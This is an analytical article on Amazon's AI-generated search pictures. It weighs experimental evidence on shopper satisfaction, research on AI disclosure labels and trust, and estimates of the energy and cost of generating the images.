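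Good measures of whether generated pictures help shoppers are how many buy something and keep it, how many searches they need, and how many give up. Taps are a weaker measure because an odd or attractive picture can get many taps without helping anyone. In *From Prompt to Product*, Krugmann and Hartmann (2025) used online experiments to show that generated designs can raise purchase intent, but stated intentions are also weaker evidence than actual purchases.

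Amazon should also count everyone in each group, including shoppers who ignore the pictures, because people who tap a picture of a couch may already be more interested in buying a couch than people who don't.

The experiment would have to be large, but not by Amazon's standards. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where *p* is the share of shoppers who buy and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose 10% of shoppers buy something and Amazon wants to detect a rise to 10.2%. Then *n* is 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.002², or 360,000 people per group, a tiny share of the shoppers who use Amazon's assistant.

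An average over all searches could hide whether generated pictures help, since they probably do little for searches like "blue T-shirt". Before the experiment starts, Amazon should identify the searches that describe something without using its trade name, and report their results separately. It should also record how closely the best real product resembles each picture a shopper taps. If generated pictures work better than real photographs only when a close match is in stock, Amazon would have good reason to stop showing pictures without one.

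## How shoppers react when the pictured item is not for sale

Krugmann and Hartmann, of the Technical University of Munich, ran the experiments closest to Amazon's feature. They asked people to describe a sneaker, showed some of them an AI-generated picture of it, and then showed them a real sneaker that resembled the picture. They finished the paper in February 2025, more than a year before Amazon's launch. The experiments test disappointment fairly directly but provide little evidence about confusion, the critics' other worry. The best evidence on confusion comes from research on AI labels.

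### A search for a dream sneaker

Participants described the shoe they wanted in six text boxes, covering its type, sole, material, pattern, laces and style. A language model turned these descriptions into a prompt for an image model, which drew the shoe from the side on a white background. An encoder trained on fashion photos converted the picture into 512 numbers, and the software used cosine similarity to find the closest of 23,946 real sneakers.

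The catalogue photos also showed the shoes from the side. This avoids a problem Amazon may face, where a search matches the room around a rug instead of the rug.

In a pilot, 83 people looked for a sneaker with either this system or the existing search of a leading US online retailer. Those who used the new system reported a 27% higher intention to buy, rated the search service 16% higher, and spent 51% less time searching. The two systems differed in too many ways to attribute these large improvements to the picture. One had a form with six boxes, the other had a search bar and filters, and they searched different collections of shoes.

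### The same kind of match, rated higher

Study 1 isolated the effect of seeing the picture. All 136 participants filled in the form and waited about 20 seconds. The software generated a picture for everyone and used it to find a match, but only one group saw the picture. The other group saw a message that the search was complete, followed by the real shoe.

On a seven-point scale, people who had seen the picture rated their satisfaction with the real shoe at 5.29 on average, compared with 4.40 for those who hadn't. Their intention to buy it was also higher, at 4.97 compared with 4.21. The software chose the shoes in the same way for both groups, so the picture must have changed how people judged them.

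Krugmann and Hartmann think the picture made people feel heard. They asked participants how accurately their description fitted the real shoe, and those who had seen the picture gave ratings 0.73 points higher. Statistically, this difference could account for the gain in satisfaction. But participants gave all their ratings after seeing the shoe, so some may have decided it fitted their description because they liked it.

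Another, less flattering explanation is that the picture may draw shoppers' attention to what it shares with the real item and away from the differences. If someone asks for a grey sneaker with a crocodile pattern and light red accents, and the closest real shoe is grey with red laces, they may forget about the crocodile pattern after seeing the picture. That would help the shop make the sale, but the customer might remember the pattern when the shoes arrive. The study didn't measure purchases or returns.

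### When the picture is wrong too

In Study 2, with 228 participants, the researchers deliberately gave half the people bad results. These participants all got the same unsuitable shoe, whatever they had typed. Some of them first saw a picture that also ignored their description but looked like the unsuitable shoe. These were the average satisfaction ratings:

| | Match fits the description | Match ignores the description |
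|---|---|---|
| Picture shown | 4.42 | 2.20 |
| No picture shown | 3.56 | 1.93 |

The picture raised satisfaction by 0.86 points when the search worked, about as much as in Study 1. When the picture and the shoe were both wrong, the difference was only 0.27 points, which could easily be due to chance. So seeing an extra image does not by itself make people like a shoe more.

The effect on intention to buy was less certain. When the search worked, intention to buy was 4.15 with the picture and 3.39 without it. If the picture made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The paper's abstract describes the increase in purchase intentions as a finding of all three experiments, which slightly overstates the evidence from this one.

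If a generated picture doesn't fit their description, Amazon's shoppers can also add a word or ignore the picture, without having to see the items it matches. The study's participants couldn't do this, so the wrong-picture groups had a worse experience than most shoppers would have in the app.

### A good picture followed by a poor match

Study 3 is the most relevant to the critics' prediction that shoppers will be drawn to a picture and then dislike what is for sale. Its 279 participants each saw an accurate or inaccurate picture, then a real shoe that either matched their description or didn't. The purchase intentions below are sums of coefficients from the paper's regression.

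| Picture | Real shoe | Satisfaction | Intention to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Good match | 4.70 | 4.17 |
| Accurate | Poor match | 3.63 | 3.21 |
| Wrong | Good match | 3.19 | 2.83 |
| Wrong | Poor match | 2.26 | 2.16 |

After shoppers saw an accurate picture, a poor match lowered their satisfaction from 4.70 to 3.63, which is below the middle of the scale. This drop doesn't show that the picture caused the disappointment critics expected, because people would like a poor match less than a good one even if they had never seen a picture.

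Study 3 can't measure the harm or show whether the critics are right, because it had no group that got the poor match without a picture. If such a group had rated the shoe 4.0, the accurate picture would have lowered the rating by 0.37 points, but if the group had given it 3.0, the picture would have raised the rating by 0.63 points.

In Study 2, the group that got a poor match and no picture had an average satisfaction of 1.93. That is far below the 3.63 in Study 3 for an accurate picture and a poor match, which suggests that the picture helped. The ratings may be roughly comparable across the two studies, because the groups with a wrong picture and a wrong shoe scored almost the same in both, 2.20 and 2.26. But the studies used different participants and different image models, and comparing groups across experiments loses the main benefit of random assignment.

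If an accurate picture raises people's hopes, a poor match should lower satisfaction more after an accurate picture than after a wrong one. In Study 3, a poor match lowered satisfaction by 1.07 points after an accurate picture and by 0.93 after a wrong one, a difference of only 0.14. That estimate is imprecise, though, and the data are also consistent with an extra drop of about one point. The comparison is also imperfect because a wrong picture itself annoys people.

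Together, these results are weak evidence against the idea that a good picture makes shoppers less satisfied with the real product. The evidence is weak partly because the researchers measured satisfaction by asking, "How satisfied are you overall with the sneaker match?" Someone who had just seen their dream sneaker may have given a higher rating because they liked the picture, even if the real shoe was wrong.

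The experiment also ended once participants had rated the shoe, so nobody had a chance to go looking for the pictured item, as critics such as Schoon expect shoppers to do. Participants were paid and lost nothing by not getting the sneaker, but a shopper who spends ten minutes looking for a dress that doesn't exist may be quite annoyed.

Krugmann and Hartmann concluded that the picture adds value however good the match is, and recommended that retailers use such pictures. Study 3 supports a narrower claim, that accurate pictures are better than wrong ones. Picture accuracy raised satisfaction by 1.45 points on average, more than the 0.99 points from a good match. The clearest warning for shops, in the third row of the table, is that a wrong picture can make people dislike a shoe that fits what they asked for.

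### From sneakers to Amazon's app

Sneakers suit this kind of search because their appearance matters a lot to people. The researchers suggested testing products such as smartwatches, for which performance matters more. Amazon has so far limited its feature to clothing and home goods. The difference from sneakers isn't a serious problem for dresses, but it matters more for couches, which have to fit through the door and cost far more than most sneakers.

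Participants also described their shoes in more detail than most people put into a search bar. They filled in six boxes, while someone who types "round rug" leaves most of the design unspecified. Amazon's pictures may therefore be further from what the shopper has in mind. However, participants rated a single match, while a shopper in the app can choose a picture and then look through many products. Seeing many loosely similar products may be less disappointing than seeing a single wrong one.

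Participants also waited about 20 seconds for a picture, whereas Amazon has to generate its pictures much faster. That speed can make them less accurate, which Study 3 suggests would be a serious drawback. The wait may also have made the picture feel specially made for the participant, which is less likely when pictures change with every word.

All three studies measured what people said they would do, not what they bought. Each also covered a single encounter with a new kind of search. Krugmann and Hartmann suggested that the benefit may come partly from novelty and fade with use.

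### What "AI image" tells a shopper

The sneaker participants had just filled in a design form and waited for the result, so they had little reason to mistake the picture for a product photo. Amazon's shoppers haven't asked for a picture, so they are more likely to make that mistake.

Amazon's safeguards against confusion are two labels it described to Android Central, "AI image" and "Find products that look like these AI images". Amazon's announcement hadn't mentioned either label, and PPC Land doubted that casual users would realise the pictures were synthetic. The labels' existence doesn't show how many shoppers read and understand them.

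Shoppers can't tell from the words "AI image" whether the pictured product exists, because shops also use AI to make pictures of real products, for example by putting a real dress on an AI-generated model. A shopper who knows this could read "AI image" and still expect to find the dress. The second line, about similar products, is more helpful because it implies that the pictured one isn't for sale, but the shopper has to work that out. "Illustration, not for sale" would be clearer and nearly as short.

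Amazon's wording, "AI image", has some support. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes earlier research in which people correctly understood "AI generated" but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Amazon's term is similarly neutral, which suits a picture meant as a suggestion.

### Do people notice labels?

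A label matters most when people can't tell from the picture itself whether it is AI-generated. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Their brains responded in much the same way to both kinds of face, but labels stating a face's source drew attention early. When a label contradicted the true source, the brain recordings suggested that people reassessed the face.

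Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Transparency*, also found that AI labels on adverts attract early glances and draw attention away from the persuasive parts of the advert. Both results are encouraging for Amazon, but people in a laboratory have little to do except look at what they are shown. Someone typing a search is also watching the keyboard, the text suggestions and several changing pictures.

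A larger test had less encouraging results. The research firm MediaScience showed video adverts to 900 people in the US, and Marketing Dive reported how many realised that AI had made them:

| Label | Viewers who knew the advert was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Icon throughout | 38% |
| Text during seconds four to six | 40% |
| Text during the first three seconds | 46% |
| Text throughout | 49% |

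Without a label, 64% of viewers didn't realise that the advert was AI-generated. Keeping text on the screen throughout reduced that to 51%, so it informed only about one in five of those who wouldn't otherwise have known. If the five groups were the same size, each had about 180 people, so the 13-point gain from continuous text is unlikely to be due to chance, but the icon's two-point gain could easily be.

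Viewers preferred icons to text, but the icon was the least effective label, so Amazon made the better choice by using words. Its label is also next to a still picture, where it should be easier to notice than text on a moving video. PPC Land's concern still looks reasonable, because the test showed that a label in plain view can fail to inform most of the people who need it.

In the interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), sighted people liked single-line AI labels because they were easy to understand, but blind and low-vision users often missed them. Poor page structure can prevent a screen reader from reading the label in a useful context. Amazon hasn't said whether it tests for this, but it could easily check whether a phone's screen reader reads out "AI image" together with each picture.

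### What labels do to trust

People generally think less of something once they know AI made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in marketplace reviews, summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also cites a study of 565 people who rated identical paintings less beautiful and less meaningful when the label credited AI instead of a person.

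The label on a generated search image is meant to reduce trust to some extent, so that shoppers stop believing the pictured item exists. A loss of trust can be a more serious problem for a news photo or a product listing. The label becomes a problem for Amazon if it discourages shoppers from tapping the picture or makes them doubt the real products that follow.

Doubts about a picture can spread to the product in it, according to *Understanding the influence of AI labels on consumer psychology* (Cheng and Nam, 2026). Cheng and Nam showed 200 people in the US a picture of a model wearing either a black dress or a black T-shirt. The caption described the model as either AI-generated or human, but the same pictures were used with both captions, and AI had made all of them.

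With the dress, the AI caption made people find the model more eerie and worry more about how the product would perform. Their score for willingness to express themselves through the dress fell from 4.37 to 1.97. With the T-shirt, the score fell from 4.71 to 4.27, which could be due to chance. Cheng and Nam attribute the contrast to the dress revealing more about its wearer.

If this carried over to Amazon, the label would do the most damage in searches where pictures are most useful, because people need more help describing an unusual dress than a T-shirt. But a drop of 2.4 points is remarkably large for a short caption, and the study used only one picture of each garment. Its self-expression score also came from questions about embarrassment and regret, such as whether other people might look down on the buyer. The caption was about the model rather than the dress, and a generated picture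 of a couch has no model that shoppers might find eerie.

In another experiment, AI had designed the clothes, which is closer to what Amazon's generator does. In *How AI disclosure influences consumers' purchase intention toward AI-generated Chinese ethnic-minority fashion*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 410 people designs based on the traditional dress of the Tujia, an ethnic minority in China. People who knew that AI had made the designs rated them less attractive, less useful and less authentic. Authenticity matters more for traditional dress than for most things on Amazon, so the effect on an ordinary shirt would probably be smaller.

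Research on adverts gives mixed evidence about whether people would tap less if told that an image was AI-generated. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study in which adverts made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than adverts by human experts, but telling people that AI was used cut the click-through rate by 31.5%. MediaScience found little harm from text labels. About half the viewers had a positive attitude to the brand with or without them, and 69% to 70% liked the labelled adverts, compared with 63% for the unlabelled one.

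The results may differ because many of MediaScience's viewers didn't notice the label. MediaScience also has an interest in the result, because it owns an AI video platform that took part in the study. If the NYU Stern result applied to search suggestions, a more noticeable label would reduce taps, and Amazon would have a commercial reason to keep the label inconspicuous. The shoppers who stopped tapping might include those who had thought the product was real.

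Labelling some images can also change how much people believe the unlabelled ones. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany a mix of real and AI-generated posts, most of them political, and asked whether the events had happened. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered belief in an AI-generated image by about 0.09. People who saw some labelled images also believed the unlabelled ones slightly more, by about 0.02.

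Something similar could happen in Amazon's app. If shoppers learn that Amazon marks AI pictures under the search bar, they may assume the unmarked photos on listings are real, although some sellers' photos are AI-generated too. The effect in the German study was small, and clearest for unlabelled images that were authentic. For unlabelled AI images, it was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

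Pawelczyk and colleagues also compared the label "AI-generated" with "Misleading" and found almost no difference. People seemed to treat both as a general reason for caution. This suggests that better wording on Amazon's label might not help much, though the researchers asked about news events, and "not for sale" is more specific than either label they tested.

### US disclosure rules

A New York law on AI in advertising took effect in early June 2026, around the time Amazon launched the feature. According to Marketing Dive, it only requires disclosure of "synthetic performers", meaning AI figures meant to look like real people. On that description, it wouldn't cover a generated picture of a rug. A generated dress on a lifelike AI model is a harder case, and it's also unclear whether a search suggestion counts as an advert.

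Many other states have passed laws requiring disclosure for certain uses of AI. We can't tell from New York's law whether any of those laws, or the general rules against deceptive advertising, apply to a picture of a product that nobody sells. A law that only required an AI label might change little in Amazon's app, since Amazon says the app already has one. Requiring shops to say that the pictured item isn't for sale would go further than Amazon's current wording.

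## What the pictures cost to make

Amazon hasn't published how much electricity it uses to make each picture. Ben Schoon of 9to5Google called the feature "wildly wasteful" but gave no figure. In researchers' measurements of other image models, generating a picture took anywhere from a small fraction of the electricity of a ChatGPT answer to about ten times as much.

### Energy per picture

Iyengar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models*, measured four image models on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. The table gives some of their results in watt-hours per picture. One watt-hour would run a 1,000-watt microwave for 3.6 seconds. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a step is one round of removing noise from the picture.

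| Model | Parameters | 256×256 pixels, 10 steps | 256×256 pixels, 50 steps | 1024×1024 pixels, 10 steps | 1024×1024 pixels, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.9 billion | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 1.08 |
| Flux.1 | 12 billion | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 2.13 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1.84 |

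Qwen-Image's large 50-step picture took even more energy, 3.58 watt-hours, with an option called guidance turned on. Guidance runs the network twice at each step so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. For comparison, Iyengar and colleagues cite 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query and 0.24 for a typical text request to Google's Gemini.

These measurements cover only the energy used by the chip. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips account for 50–70% of a data centre's power, so the total energy used is roughly 1.4 to 2 times the measured amount.

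On the other hand, Iyengar and colleagues generated one picture at a time, while a busy service can process several together and use its chips more efficiently. This matters a lot for text models, for which *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* found that prominent energy estimates based on unrealistic operating conditions were 4 to 20 times too high. The error is probably smaller for pictures. Chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, but Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* that image models already run chips at close to full power.

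### Steps, resolution and size

Each step is a full pass through the network, so five times as many steps use about five times as much energy. These passes make up over 90% of the computation, and the rest processes the text and converts the result into pixels.

Each pass uses more energy when the picture is larger. Flux.1 and Qwen-Image divide a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 256 patches for the small size in the table and 4,096 for the large one. The large size has 16 times as many patches but uses only five to seven times as much energy, partly because some of the work doesn't depend on the picture's size. Flux.1 always processes 512 pieces of text, however short the description, while Qwen-Image averaged 12 in these tests. This probably helps explain why Flux.1 used more energy than Qwen-Image, which is a larger model. It would also make Flux.1 a poor choice for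 small pictures with short descriptions, such as "round rug".

A bigger model does more arithmetic in each step, but the number of steps can affect energy use more than model size does. Chung, Wu and colleagues found that Hunyuan-DiT (1.5 billion parameters, 50 steps) used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8.1 billion parameters, 28 steps) when both ran at their default settings. Energy per picture varied 20-fold across all the image models they tested.

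### Models that need only a few steps

*ArcFlow* (2026) reports that a standard model needs 40 to 100 steps to make a picture. That is too slow for a search bar, so developers usually use *distillation*, training a "student" model to do in one step what its "teacher" does in several. According to *DreamLite* (2026), such methods often need only four to eight steps to produce acceptable quality, and some models need only one.

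*High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes a two-step model trained from an eight-step one. The two-step model came close to the eight-step model overall but was less reliable with complex scenes, secondary objects and dense text. A picture of a rug on a plain floor avoids most of these problems. A furnished room containing a couch with woven side panels is harder to generate, and a mistake in the panels would defeat the purpose of the picture.

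The energy savings could be large. In Iyengar and colleagues' measurements, a small Qwen-Image picture took about 18 joules per step, plus about 4 joules regardless of the number of steps. If a distilled version used the same energy per step, two steps would take about 40 joules, or 0.011 watt-hours. Stable Diffusion 2, a much smaller and older model, used a similar amount for ten steps.

Speed alone doesn't make image generation energy-efficient. Baseten, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, has sped up Qwen-Image on Nvidia's newer B200 chip, and *Sub-second image generation with Flux.2 [dev] and Qwen-Image* reports a time of 0.87 seconds per picture. A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts, so each picture could still use up to 0.24 watt-hours.

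Generating a picture as fast as possible can also waste energy. Chung, Liu and colleagues used 21% less energy with Stable Diffusion 2.1 by letting a picture take 3.63 seconds instead of choosing the fastest setup. Amazon has less room for this trade-off, since its job advertisement mentions "strict latency requirements".

### Drawing fewer and smaller pictures

Amazon can save the most by not generating pictures that nobody needs. The classifiers described in its job ad could skip searches like "rug pad 8x10". In Amazon's study of voice shopping, people opened the image gallery after 20% of requests. If typed searches were similar, a perfect filter would prevent 80% of the pictures. A small language model used as a classifier also needs energy, but far less than an image generator.

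The app could also wait for a pause in typing before drawing pictures. If it shows four pictures at a time and draws a new set after every word of "round blue and cream rug", it makes 20 pictures, 16 of which are out of date by the time the shopper finishes typing. If it waits until the shopper stops, it makes four. But then the shopper can't see the picture develop, which is the part of the feature Amazon advertises.

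Generating smaller pictures saves energy with little harm to the search results. Amazon's 2024 visual search system shrank every picture to 224 by 224 pixels before comparing it with products, so such a system would discard most of the detail in a 1024-pixel picture. If a small picture looks too rough on a phone, a separate model can enlarge it. Chung, Liu and colleagues suggested that this may use less energy than generating the picture at full size.

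Storing and reusing pictures for common phrases such as "blue rug" would be worthwhile because it would cut costs mainly for searches where the pictures help least. Long, unusual descriptions would still need new pictures.

Amazon hasn't disclosed which of these methods it uses.

### What a day of searches might use

Amazon hasn't published how many searches trigger the pictures, how many pictures each search produces or how much energy they take. The job ad refers to "hundreds of millions of customers worldwide", but the feature launched only in the US app and for two categories. The figures below are therefore assumptions. The low case is a small picture made by an efficient model after the shopper pauses in typing. The high case is a large picture made by a large model and redrawn after each of five words.

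| Assumption | Low case | High case | High case with only this assumption lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches with pictures per day | 10 million | 100 million | 80 MWh per day |
| Pictures per search | 4 | 20 | 160 MWh per day |
| Energy per picture | 0.01 Wh | 0.4 Wh | 20 MWh per day |
| **Total for the chips** | **0.4 MWh per day** | **800 MWh per day** | |

The high case is 2,000 times the low one. Energy per picture, which Amazon largely controls, contributes the most to that gap, with a factor of 40, compared with ten for the number of searches and five for the pictures per search.

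The total, including the rest of the data centre, is between about 0.6 and 1,600 megawatt-hours a day. If a US home uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, that would supply about 20 homes in the low case and about 53,000 in the high case. The low figure would be trivial for a company of Amazon's size, but the high one would be a lot of electricity for search suggestions.

Chip time probably costs more than electricity. Suppose a chip costs $4 an hour, a small picture takes a tenth of a second and a large one takes a second. The pictures for one search would cost about 0.04 cents in the low case and 2.2 cents in the high case, for daily totals of roughly $4,400 and $2.2 million. Amazon runs its own data centres, so it may pay less.

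### Looking up photographs instead

Schoon's alternative, a row of real product photos, would be much cheaper. The shop would compute the photos' embeddings in advance, so for each search it would only have to turn the typed words into an embedding and find the nearest photos.

Small language models give a rough idea of the energy needed to process the words. On AI Energy Score, a public leaderboard of AI energy use, the text model distilgpt2 uses 1.31 watt-hours per 1,000 queries, or about 0.0013 each. Producing an embedding should take less, since the model processes the words once and doesn't write a reply. Even at 0.0013 watt-hours, one lookup would use about a thirtieth of the energy of four pictures in the low case. In the high case, five lookups, one after each word, would use about 1/1,200 of the energy of the 20 pictures.

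This leaves out the comparison with the catalogue, which also takes little computation. A full comparison with a billion products, each represented by 500 numbers, takes about a trillion arithmetic operations, and approximate search needs far fewer. Generating a small picture with Qwen-Image in ten steps takes about 37 trillion operations by Iyengar and colleagues' formula.

Schoon is right that generating pictures uses much more computing than using product photos, but the extra computing isn't wasted if the pictures help shoppers find products that they would miss with the photos.

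### GenIR's extra computing

GenIR, the experiment in which an AI searcher revised its description after seeing a generated picture, is one of the few studies to report both the computing resources such pictures require and their benefit. Yang and colleagues measured computing time but not energy use. A round with their best image model took 16 seconds, compared with two seconds for a round of verbal questions, and used three times as much chip memory. After five rounds, the picture method had found 6.9 more targets per 100 searches.

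GenIR found almost as many targets with its first picture as verbal questions did after five rounds, so comparing their computing time for a single round is partly misleading. The picture takes 16 seconds, eight times as long as one verbal round, but five verbal rounds take ten seconds and would also require a real shopper to answer five questions.

The later pictures improved the search much less for the time they took. Rounds six to ten took another 80 seconds and found only about one more target per 100 searches. Yang and colleagues suggested "adaptive generation", which would skip the picture in rounds where it is unlikely to improve the search. They didn't test this, but their results suggest it could save a lot of computing with little loss.

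They also suggested distilled models and fewer steps. A version of Flux.1 that used only five steps took 12 seconds a round and found the target 95.1% of the time after five rounds. Lumina used 50 steps, took 27 seconds a round and reached 96.6%. The faster model's pictures were nearly as good for searching, though the number of steps may not explain the whole gap because the models are different.

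### What would make the pictures wasteful

A cost is wasteful if it is large for the benefit it brings. For generated pictures, one way to measure this is the energy needed for each additional shopper who finds something they want:

$$\text{energy per extra success} = \frac{\text{extra energy per search}}{\text{extra share of searches that succeed}}$$

The generated pictures should be compared with a row of real photos, whose energy use is small enough to ignore here. In the high case, the chips use 8 watt-hours to make the pictures for one search. If the pictures help one additional shopper in every 100 searches, that is 800 watt-hours per additional shopper helped, enough to drive an electric delivery van about a mile and a half. In the low case, it is 4 watt-hours, which hardly anyone would call wasteful. If the pictures work no better than photos, they help no additional shoppers, and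 the energy is wasted even in the low case.

Schoon's accusation therefore can't be judged from the cost alone, and Amazon hasn't published the benefit. Amazon may well know what the benefit is, since the job ad includes running "large-scale online experiments" to measure the effect on customer engagement and search success.
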